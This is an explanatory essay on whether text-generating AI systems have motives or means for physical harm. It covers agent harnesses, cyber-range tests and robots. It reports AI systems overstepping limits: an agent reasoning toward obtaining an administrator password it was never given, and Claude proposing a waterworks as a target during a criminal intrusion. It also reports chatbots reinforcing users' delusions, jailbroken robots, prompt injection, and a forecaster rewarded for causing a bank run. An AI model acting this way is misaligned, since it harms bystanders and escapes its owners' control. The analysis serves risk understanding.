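# Whether AI systems trained to produce information would have reasons to do harm in the physical world

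## The argument that a text generator has neither motive nor means

A language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece by assigning probabilities to what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Some researchers fear that systems developed from them could cause harm on a huge scale, up to human extinction. A common reply is that this fear is confused, because a program that only produces text has no motive to hurt anyone and no means of doing it. The reply is partly right, but how far depends on what one means by a motive and on what other software connects the model to the world.

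A language model reads and produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. An illustration in the Lamarr Institute's *Why AI Is Not Sentient* (2026) shows the phrase "Artificial intelligence is" branching into possible next words, each with its probability. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. When the model gives the true next token a low probability, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely.

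In steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. Developers train a language model to produce information.
2. Training of that kind gives the model no ends of its own in the world.
3. The model's output has effects in the world only if a person acts on it.
4. So the model has no motive to do physical harm (from 1 and 2) and no means of doing it (from 3).

Deliberate harm requires both a motive and a means, so showing that a system lacks either one is enough to rule it out. Unintended harm requires only a means, as when a lorry's brakes fail. The system could therefore be dangerous even if premise 2 is true. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and even that premise leaves a gap, because people act on what they read, sometimes foolishly and sometimes with bad intentions of their own.

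### Noah Smith's case, and his revision of it

The fullest plain statement of the argument comes from an economist and blogger, Noah Smith (2023), in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (an LLM is a large language model). He wrote it a few months after the release of ChatGPT. His method was sensible. He listed ways in which humanity might die out fairly quickly, among them nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide and extermination by robots, and looked for a route from a chatbot to each. He also had a particular story in view, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of those who expect AI to kill everyone, had partly sketched. In it AI programs break into a banking system, steal millions, pose as a university, order proteins from an unsuspecting laboratory and pay somebody to release the resulting bacterium. Smith held that language models could do almost none of this, and his grounds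 come down to four claims that one can check:

- A model runs only when a person prompts it. Someone could leave it running, at considerable expense, but Smith saw no reason to expect anything except more text.
- A model cannot deal with a bank's systems or disguise its internet address.
- A model cannot direct a robot, because robots do not act by reading and interpreting text.
- A model can therefore do harm only through people, by teaching them something dangerous or by persuading them to do something terrible.

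He also saw little danger in the last item. A chatbot that taught terrorists how to make a weapon would have taken the method from books or the web, where a determined search would have found it anyway. Cults and despots already talk people into atrocities, so he thought a civilisation that talk could destroy would not have lasted in any case. He also expected that once one chatbot had urged something mad, everyone would be on guard against the rest.

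The second claim has a large exception, which is that models cannot do these things "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do." This makes it a claim about what engineers had built by early 2023 rather than about what language models are, and the same is true of the first and third claims. Smith acknowledged in places that engineers might one day combine language models with other programs into something autonomous. A reader complained under the post that he was attacking a straw man, since hardly anyone in AI safety thought the chatbots of the day would end the world; researchers worried about them as a step towards more powerful systems. The complaint seems fair with regard to safety researchers, but plenty of people outside the field do hold the view Smith defended, and they tend to leave out his exception.

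Engineers later built agents. An agent is a model that runs inside a harness and takes many steps towards a task without a person approving each one. For example, someone might tell an agent to find out why a website keeps failing, then leave it to work alone, and it might repair the site or ruin it. The harness is the software around the model. It carries out the model's tool calls (output in a fixed format that requests an action, such as running a command or making a purchase), returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. With a harness, most of the prompts come from a program, so Smith's first claim no longer holds.

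In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith (2026) changes his mind about a good deal and says where he went wrong, but he still defends the old argument for chatbots. He thinks he would have been correct if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs", because a chatbot is one kind of user interface, while a language model is a technology with many other uses. He had missed that computer code is also a language, and in one respect an easier one to learn than English, because a machine can verify whether code works. His defence is sound, but if the argument holds for chatbots and fails for language models, then whether premise 3 is true depends in each case on what somebody has connected the model to.

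He has changed his view on robots much less. He argues that for AI to do without humanity, it would need to control an entire automated production chain, from mining and refining to chip-making, data centres and the manufacture of more robots. Robotics remains fairly rudimentary, and he expects AI to depend on people for physical work for years. He also thinks that an AI clever enough to run the whole chain would see that peaceful coexistence would serve it better than genocide. This is a hope about the AI's motives, and it rests mainly on an analogy with richer and better-educated human societies.

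His new fears involve software and biology. He thinks that nearly all farm machinery in rich countries depends on code, that AI will soon write most of that code, and that people would begin to starve within weeks if the machines stopped. He ranks this risk fairly low because, with many competing AI companies, one firm's system could repair the damage done by another's. His greatest fear is a human terrorist who strips the safeguards from a capable model and has it design viruses and break into automated laboratories to make them. He has dropped the comparison with a search engine here without saying so. He cites a test, by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and elsewhere, of how well people and models could troubleshoot complex laboratory procedures. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored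 43.8%. Search engines are rather bad at troubleshooting, so the result counts against the 2023 argument, although doing well on a written test is still well short of making a working weapon.

In an interview with Liron Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith put the chance of extinction or the collapse of civilisation by such routes at about 10%. The figure has little basis. He questioned several AI models, which started at 1.5%, and by his own account badgered them up to 10%. He also noticed a cluster of expert forecasts at about that level. His reasoning about the order of events is more useful. He expects extreme intelligence and autonomy to arrive before "volition, consistency, and a stable objective function", so that AI will be like a genie before it is like a god, and he thinks the genie is more dangerous. In his two leading scenarios, a person orders a catastrophe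 and the agents carry it out, or an agent misreads a harmless order as a catastrophic one. Neither requires the AI to be hostile to us. He finds some comfort in reports of agents going off track, partly because such agents might also fail a murderous user. By September, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), he was calling for sceptics to be "properly scared".

### Whether computers want anything

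Smith's 2023 post is mostly about means. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, argues the point about motive better in Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), which he wrote after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Fortnow says the book starts by granting that AI has no wants of its own, proposes to reason about it as though it did, and later drops the "as though". He prefers to think of any computer as a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a device that follows simple instructions, reads input and memory, and produces output without wanting anything.

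Fortnow knows that simple instructions can produce behaviour nobody can foresee. Roughly stated, Rice's theorem is that no general procedure can take any program's code and determine whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs or none have that property. Fortnow argues that our failure to understand a program is not evidence that it has desires. Where an AI seems to pursue goals, he writes, that is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency." He worries instead about people misusing AI maliciously or trusting it when they shouldn't.

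His warning against sliding from "as though" to "is" seems right, since talk of what an AI wants easily brings in spite, ambition or fear of death, which nobody has shown to be there. But he also concedes that training can produce goal-directed behaviour, and this matters more for the present question than his main thesis. Such behaviour can harm people in pursuit of the goal, and the harm is no less because the goal came from training. A guided missile is dangerous even though engineers chose its target and nobody thinks the missile wants to hit it. Rice's theorem offers little reassurance either, since it limits what anyone can guarantee about a program from its code.

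One reader replying to the post asked whether Fortnow thought that human brains do something fundamentally different from computation; if they don't, then computation can evidently produce agents that at least strongly appear to have desires. Another cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, and suggested that language models might fit that stance better than ordinary programs do. Neither reply shows that computers want things, but both suggest that the description "it only follows instructions" gives Fortnow's argument less support than it needs, because the same description may be true of humans.

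### Three senses of having a reason

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides using the word "reason" differently. It can mean a *felt desire*, as when someone acts out of anger, hunger or fear. It can mean a *behavioural goal*, an outcome that a system keeps steering towards when obstacles change, whether or not it feels anything. It can also mean an *instrumental reason*, a reason to do something because it helps with another goal, including one that someone else has assigned.

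The objection is strongest against the idea that a text generator feels desire. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, draw on neuroscience to argue that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *Why LLMs are Not Sentient*, traces feelings to the fact that living things must constantly maintain themselves. An organism dies unless it finds energy, repairs damage and counters threats, so some states are good for it and others bad, and it registers the difference through feelings. Language models do not maintain themselves in this way. The science fiction author Ted Chiang makes a related point about the characters a model portrays. He argues, as reported by Toohey (2026) in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, that a model can write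 a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan without bringing either man to life, and that the helpful assistant users talk to is just as fictional.

Heylighen concludes from these claims about consciousness, which others dispute, that fears of an AI rebellion are misplaced and that the problem of making present-day AI safe is much less severe than many assume. Even if the claims are all true, only part of this follows. A model with no metabolism to protect lacks the built-in stake in survival that every animal has, which removes one familiar source of conflict. The rest would follow only if a system had to feel something about an outcome in order to steer towards it. A chess program steers towards winning, and finds another line of attack when one is blocked, presumably without feeling anything about the result.

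That is the behavioural sense, which the more careful pessimists also use, and anyone can test for it by moving the obstacle and watching what the system does. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) predict that AI far beyond human ability will very likely "exhibit goal-oriented behavior" and very likely pursue the wrong goals. The prediction may be mistaken, but showing that machines have no feelings would not refute it. In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, Cheung distinguishes using human words to predict what an agent will do from treating the agent as human in every respect, and observes that the second habit can falsely reassure people as well as frighten them. The fact that a person would not go to absurd lengths over a silly test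 does not show that an agent would not.

Instrumental reasons require even less. Suppose a company tells an agent to get its website working by morning, and the repair needs an administrator's password that nobody has given it. There is now a reason within that task to obtain the password, just as there is a reason to castle early in chess. The reason comes from the assignment and the situation. Whether a given model acts on it or stops to ask depends on that model's training and has to be checked.

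In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) accepts premise 2 almost word for word. He holds that living things have purposes of their own, while AI agents at present act for purposes that others impose on them. Yet he insists that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, do have purposes. An agent can do harm while acting only on somebody else's purpose, as a demolition crew does when it knocks down the wrong house. So even if a model has no ends of its own, we can still ask what it will do with the ends people give it.

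An AI can also do harm without a harmful goal of its own, because a person supplies one or because something goes wrong. Sceptics tend to handle these cases well. Zack Korman's *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) takes an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal as evidence that the real danger is mundane, and that AI companies make it worse by their preoccupation with a coming machine god. Jerry Kaplan, who took one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, told Claire Lehmann in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026) that it is complete nonsense to think these systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up. He may well be right to dismiss that story, which is about felt desire. But he also compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and says that agents are different, which means giving up premise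 3 at least for agents.

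## How a model's output reaches the physical world

The effect of a model's text on the world depends on the tools in its harness. Only some tools require a person to act before the text has an effect. The system's owner can decide whether to require this for each tool, and often does so without much thought.

### From text to action

An agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, with short instructions for using each one. The model replies with text, which may include ordinary prose as well as tool calls, which developers train models to write. The harness scans the text for tool calls. When it finds one, it checks that the tool exists and that the call includes the right details, then runs the matching program. The harness adds the result, such as a temperature, a web page or an error message, to the conversation as text, and the model continues from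 there. The loop ends when the model writes a reply with no tool call or when the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

Suppose a cheese wholesaler puts an agent in charge of her cold stores overnight. She connects it to the thermometers and thermostats, a timer, a search engine, her email and a company card with a modest limit. One night goes like this:

1. At 2.10 a.m. a monitoring program finds that store 2 has been above its limit of 5°C for twenty minutes and now stands at 9°C. The program starts the model and passes it these facts, together with the owner's standing instructions.
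2. The model writes a tool call for the last six hours of readings. The harness fetches them, and they show a steady climb since midnight.
3. The model writes a call that amounts to "set the thermostat in store 2 to 1°C". The harness sends the number over the internet to the thermostat, which makes the compressor run harder. The harness then returns a line of text confirming the new setting.
4. Nothing runs between one call and the next, so the model cannot simply wait. It sets the timer, and the harness starts it again at 2.40. The store has warmed to 9.5°C.
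5. Since colder settings have not helped, the model's next text identifies a mechanical fault as the likely cause. It searches for a refrigeration engineer with a night service, emails one, pays the call-out fee and sends him the door code.
6. At 4 a.m. the engineer lets himself in and replaces a fan. The model emails the owner a report, and the loop ends.

By the end of the night, the model's text has changed the speed of a motor and brought an engineer across town in a van. The owner could have been asked for approval at several points. She could have set the harness to hold every thermostat change until she approved it on her phone, but a setting that is so easy to change back is hardly worth waking her for. Requiring her approval makes more sense for the payment and the door code, because money is hard to recover and a code can't be taken back once someone knows it. The engineer could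 also have stepped in, but he sees an ordinary job and has no reason to question it. The owner made her most important decision weeks earlier, when she chose which tools to connect.

The harness enforces all of these checks. A well-trained model may stop and ask for permission even when nothing forces it to, but the owner cannot rely on that behavior the way she can rely on an enforced check.

If the thermometer had slipped off its bracket and was resting against a warm pipe, the model could take the same steps, each reasonable given the readings, but run the compressor all night and freeze the stock. In a hospital pharmacy, the same mistake could ruin a supply of vaccines.

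The wholesaler's tools are narrow, but many agents get a web browser or a command line, with which a user runs programs by typing instructions. Such an agent can reach more or less whatever a person could reach from the same keyboard with the same passwords, so listing its tools gives little idea of what it can access. The loop also has a weakness that ordinary software mostly lacks. The model receives both instructions and information as text, so a web page or an email can include a sentence that the model treats as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it means a stranger may be able to steer somebody else's agent.

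### Agents that run without a prompt

A model can run without anyone typing a prompt, as happened in the cold store. A scheduler can start it every morning at six, or it can start at any moment in response to an incoming email, a delivery, a fall in a share price or a message from another agent. The model can also schedule its own next run, as it did with the timer.

Ordinary consumers now have agents of this kind. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects, without waiting for a request. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up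 accounts for Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half. The number of people whose agents can do much is probably smaller, because setting up an account doesn't by itself give the agent access to a user's email and bank card.

It is harder to establish how closely people watch AI agents. The best figures come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. New users of its coding agent had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, only about 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. That proportion is reassuring, but agents take so many actions that the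 total could still be large. The figures also date from early 2026, before Dots or Muse existed.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a time horizon to measure how much an agent can do alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon by how long a human expert would need for the same task. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the agent itself may need ten minutes or a whole day. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the 50% horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best figure was about an hour.

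The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks really take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

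A more serious complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. METR needs tasks it can score mechanically, and real work seldom fits that requirement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. He finds that an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, which would put the real horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The two sides disagree by less than these ratios suggest, because Naam is criticizing an extrapolation rather than METR's direct measurements, and he uses 80% reliability where METR's headline figure uses 50%. Still, his figures give reason to doubt that present-day agents can be left to work alone for a week.

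A short horizon, though, gives only limited reassurance about physical harm. A person could do everything the agent did in the cold store in well under half an hour, and changing the thermostat took a single line. Long horizons matter for schemes that need many steps to go right, such as breaking into a well-guarded network. An unreliable agent can still do damage if an owner has already given it access, and its unreliability may be the cause.

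A model's output can reach the physical world through people, robots, laboratories that take orders online, and software that runs equipment. So far, injuries have been documented only for the route through people. Evidence on the other three comes mainly from tests and supervised projects, and the worst confirmed result is some broken equipment. Scenarios in which an AI system uses any of these routes to kill many people remain conjecture.

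### People who follow advice or take a job

Advice can have physical effects without a harness, because a person can act on it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, developed hallucinations and stayed for three weeks. His doctors never saw the conversation, but when they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. A bromide salt can replace a chloride one for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received an answer that was correct for those purposes but not for his diet.

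Several lawsuits seek to hold AI companies responsible for deaths. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead in May 2025, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and other families. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its rules, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman who had not used ChatGPT herself, sued after her son killed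 her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her.

Allegations are unproven, and a settlement leaves the question of cause open. People in despair now talk to chatbots, so some suicides would follow such conversations even if chatbots had no effect. But the proposed mechanism is plausible, because over weeks of private conversation, a system that tends to agree with its user can strengthen a belief that a friend would have challenged. In all these cases a person had to act on the text before any harm occurred, as the objection requires, but this gave little protection because that person was ill, was very young or simply trusted the answer.

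Agents can also pay people to do physical work. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model could set prices, look for suppliers and email Andon Labs' staff to request tasks such as restocking. The staff did this work, but the shop lost money, partly because the model sold metal cubes below cost. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, people list their skills and hourly rates, and any agent can book them for an errand. When Reece Rogers of Wired tried working there in its first weeks, he found mostly publicity for AI companies and little real demand.

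An agent with money can already get things carried, bought or photographed, and an ordinary courier would probably do as well as a specialised website. Like any anonymous employer, it is limited by banks that check identities and by people who refuse jobs that look criminal. However, an agent could divide a harmful project into errands that each look innocent, so that no worker sees enough to refuse. This is credible because human criminals do it with couriers, but there seems to be no confirmed case in which an agent hired people on its own initiative and somebody got hurt.

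### Software that runs equipment

In a factory or a waterworks, programmable logic controllers usually run the pumps and valves. These are small, rugged computers that read sensors and switch machinery on and off. Staff supervise them from ordinary computers, which many companies link to the office network so that managers can see the data. An agent could therefore reach the machinery if the owner gave it access, as the cheese wholesaler did, or if it broke into the office network and moved from there to the computers that supervise the controllers.

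The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can break into computer networks. It builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and gives an agent a target inside them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended office network. AISI reported at the time that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of that range, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to deal with industrial equipment.

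AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month, reports that a later version of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. These were small networks without defenders, and the agent started with a foothold inside. AISI said it could not tell how such skills would carry over to defended systems in the real world.

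AISI meant its next test to be much harder. It spent five months building a range called Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a commercial research company, not a power station. It has stronger protections than the earlier ranges, and nobody planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

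Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." These times are elapsed hours, unlike METR's horizons, and they show that an agent can now pursue one difficult goal for a day or more without human guidance. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

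The test also had large gaps, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same results from the released versions.
- The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion.
- Some standard Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
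- A mistake in the configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

A watchful security team might well have caught an intruder that needed fifteen hours. But real companies may be easier to attack than the small, tidy simulated network, because they have forgotten machines and careless users. AISI also thinks that bigger budgets, better harnesses or a human guide could improve the models' results. The test is strong evidence that agents can defeat good static defences, but it does not show how they would perform against people actively defending a network.

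There is less evidence of AI systems making machinery do something in particular than of their gaining control of networks. In one case, researchers at Vedere Labs, part of the security company Forescout, used Claude to help adapt an attack on one model of industrial controller to work on another. The work accidentally destroyed the hardware, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), an entry in the organisation's register of AI incidents. This shows that code from a language model can physically break a machine, even by mistake. But the researchers had to give the model a good deal of guidance, so the case hardly shows an AI system attacking industry by itself.

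In February 2026, it emerged that an unknown person had used Claude and OpenAI's models to break into several Mexican government bodies, including a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the intruder had shown no interest in industrial systems and little knowledge of them. While surveying the office network, Claude identified one server as a gateway to the utility's industrial equipment, rated it a valuable target and looked for ways in. Its attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder ever reached the equipment. A person ran the operation, but it was the model's idea to target the waterworks, which suggests that harmful aims don't always come from the user, although this user was already a criminal who had asked for targets.

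Dragos, which sells industrial security, says that claims about AI disabling infrastructure by itself go beyond anything it has seen in real attacks. Its opinion deserves some weight because it has no commercial reason to play down the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 broke into real systems, but nothing suggests that they reached any machinery.

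Cyberattacks can injure people without touching an industrial controller. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital said a year later that the resulting long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. No language model is known to have been involved in that attack. AISI has shown that AI agents can compromise a network when prompted, though only in simulation. There seems to be no confirmed case in which an AI system compromised a network and someone died as a result.

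### Robots

In July 2023, Google DeepMind presented RT-2, an early vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Noah Smith had claimed only months earlier that robots do not act by reading and interpreting text, and RT-2 made that claim out of date. Its engineers divided each type of movement, such as shifting the gripper sideways or turning the wrist, into 256 possible values and gave each value its own token. To move the arm, the model generates a short string of these tokens the same way it generates words. The arm moves slightly, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats one to three times a second. Many newer systems add a separate component that produces a smooth sequence of movements all at once, but they still start from a model that learned from text and images.

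RT-2 succeeded on 62% of tasks in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 32% for the system before it. By late 2025, the best results on practised tasks were much higher. The company Physical Intelligence trained its model π*0.6 partly on the model's own attempts at making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry. This training roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of these tasks, and a robot running the model made coffee for most of a day.

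Results were far worse on long and unfamiliar jobs. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which set 50 household tasks in a simulated home, the winning entry scored 26%, including partial credit. Andon Labs' *Butter-Bench* (2025) tested the other way of using a language model, which is to have it give high-level orders to a robot that can already drive itself around. The robot had to find and deliver butter in an office. The best model scored 40%, while people steering the same robot averaged 95%. All these figures are about a year old, and the best systems of late 2026 presumably do better.

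Robots have killed people since at least 1979, when a mechanical arm at a Ford plant in Michigan struck a worker named Robert Williams. A machine needs only mass and speed to kill someone. Language models make robots more flexible, which also creates new ways for them to go wrong. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey et al., 2024) showed that written prompts could get past the safeguards of three systems (a robot dog, a wheeled vehicle and a simulated self-driving car) and make them carry out harmful instructions every time. The intent to harm came from the people writing the prompts. Researchers have thus shown that a robot controlled by a language model could injure someone, but there seems to be no well-documented case outside the laboratory.

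For now, the main limits are mechanical. Robots are expensive, fragile and few, they need charging and repair, and they handle objects poorly. An AI system that needed to move something soon would do better to hire a person. A robot workforce that could operate and maintain itself without people is still conjecture, and how long that remains true depends on engineering rather than on any fact about language models.

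### Laboratories that take their orders online

Users of an automated laboratory don't have to build a good robot, because the lab already has robots that do a limited range of things well. A customer sends in an experiment as a computer file, machines measure and mix the liquids, and the lab sends back the data. Since the instructions and the results are both text, the customer can be a language model.

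*GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a laboratory of this kind belonging to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of cell extracts and chemicals, with no living cells. The mixture has many ingredients that affect one another, so finding a cheap recipe takes a lot of trial and error. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments for plastic plates with 384 small wells each. The laboratory ran each batch and returned the measurements, which the model analysed to design the next one.

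The team ran this loop six times and tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, it took three rounds and two months to beat the best earlier recipe, cutting the cost of the protein by 40%. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* also reports a 27% increase in yield, and credits the combined system with designing and running the experiments, interpreting the data and forming new hypotheses. The loop is the same as in the cold-store example, but with better equipment, and it produced a useful discovery about the physical world.

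People still prepared and handled the chemicals and improved the procedures, which OpenAI says requires experienced operators. The result covers one fluorescent protein, which is easy to measure, in one type of mixture. The team also put a program between the model and the machines that rejected any experiment the robots could not physically carry out. A harness can stop a bad order at this point, but this program tested only for feasibility, not for danger. Checking for danger would require information about what a mixture is for, which is much harder to write down than the volume of a well. OpenAI says it deals with biological risks separately, through its safety framework.

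In the story that Eliezer Yudkowsky partly sketched, an AI orders proteins for a weapon from a laboratory that does not know their purpose. Ordering proteins now looks quite ordinary. The rest would require a working design, and nobody has shown that an AI system can produce one for a weapon of that kind. It would also require a series of suppliers to miss what they were making. Many companies that sell custom DNA screen both sequences and customers to prevent this. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that the screening software missed some hazardous proteins that AI tools had redesigned, which existed only as digital designs. The software's makers then released improvements that caught most of them. Much of this screening has been voluntary, so a buyer rejected by one company may still find another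 that does not screen.

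## What training on prediction does and does not reward

The cold store, the laboratories and the robots concern whether a text generator has the means to do harm. The other half of the objection concerns motive. Premise 2 holds that training a model to produce information gives it no ends of its own. The way pretraining is scored supports much of this, but only because the text being predicted already exists. If a forecast can change the outcome before it is scored, the incentives look quite different.

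### The pretraining loss

At each position in a text, the training program takes the token that really comes next and calculates the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The pretraining loss is the average of these numbers over the whole text:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token at that position. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the correct next word is the one that occurs in the text (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025).

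*Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates next-word prediction with the opening of a Douglas Adams title, "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The title continues with "all", so the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. The model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77, for a loss of 0.26, and the average over the two positions is 0.54. If Adams had written "your" instead of "all", the first loss would have been 1.90. If training raised the probability of "all" to 0.60, the loss for "all" would fall to 0.51.

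This score also penalizes both overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose "all" follows in 70% of similar passages. A model that gives it a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for a model that gives it 0.9 and 0.69 for one that gives it 0.5. Statisticians call this kind of score a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

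All of this supports the sceptic. Adams finished his title decades ago, and the probability a model assigns to "all" can't change it. Nor can the model steer the passage towards easier text, because the training program supplies the real next token each time, whatever the model predicted. Since there are no readers during pretraining, skill at influencing them could not have improved the model's score.

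Training on prediction doesn't reward a model for influencing the world, but it doesn't penalise influence either. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, agree that a model trained on historical text has no incentive to take account of its own effect on the world. They add that it has no incentive to ignore its effects either, because the training text has no examples in which a prediction should have changed the world and didn't. How the model behaves once people act on its output therefore depends on how it generalises, which the loss does not determine.

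Models' output now ends up on the web, and so in the text that later models learn from. Deployed models can therefore change the training data, an effect that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes for predictive systems in general. But pretraining doesn't reward the earlier model for this effect, because its own pretraining is over, and the later model can't alter the text it is trained on either.

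### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of the probability that a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is 50% or more, savers who read it panic, and the probability of a run is 99%. If it is lower, most stay calm, and the probability is 20%. A week later, someone checks whether there was a run and gives the system a logarithmic score, which is the pretraining loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better and zero is perfect.

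| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.93 |

For the first row, the sum is 0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01, or about −0.06. For the third, it is 0.20 × ln 0.20 + 0.80 × ln 0.80, or about −0.50. Both forecasts are honest because each gives the true probability once savers have read it. But the forecaster scores much better by announcing 0.99, which ruins the bank.

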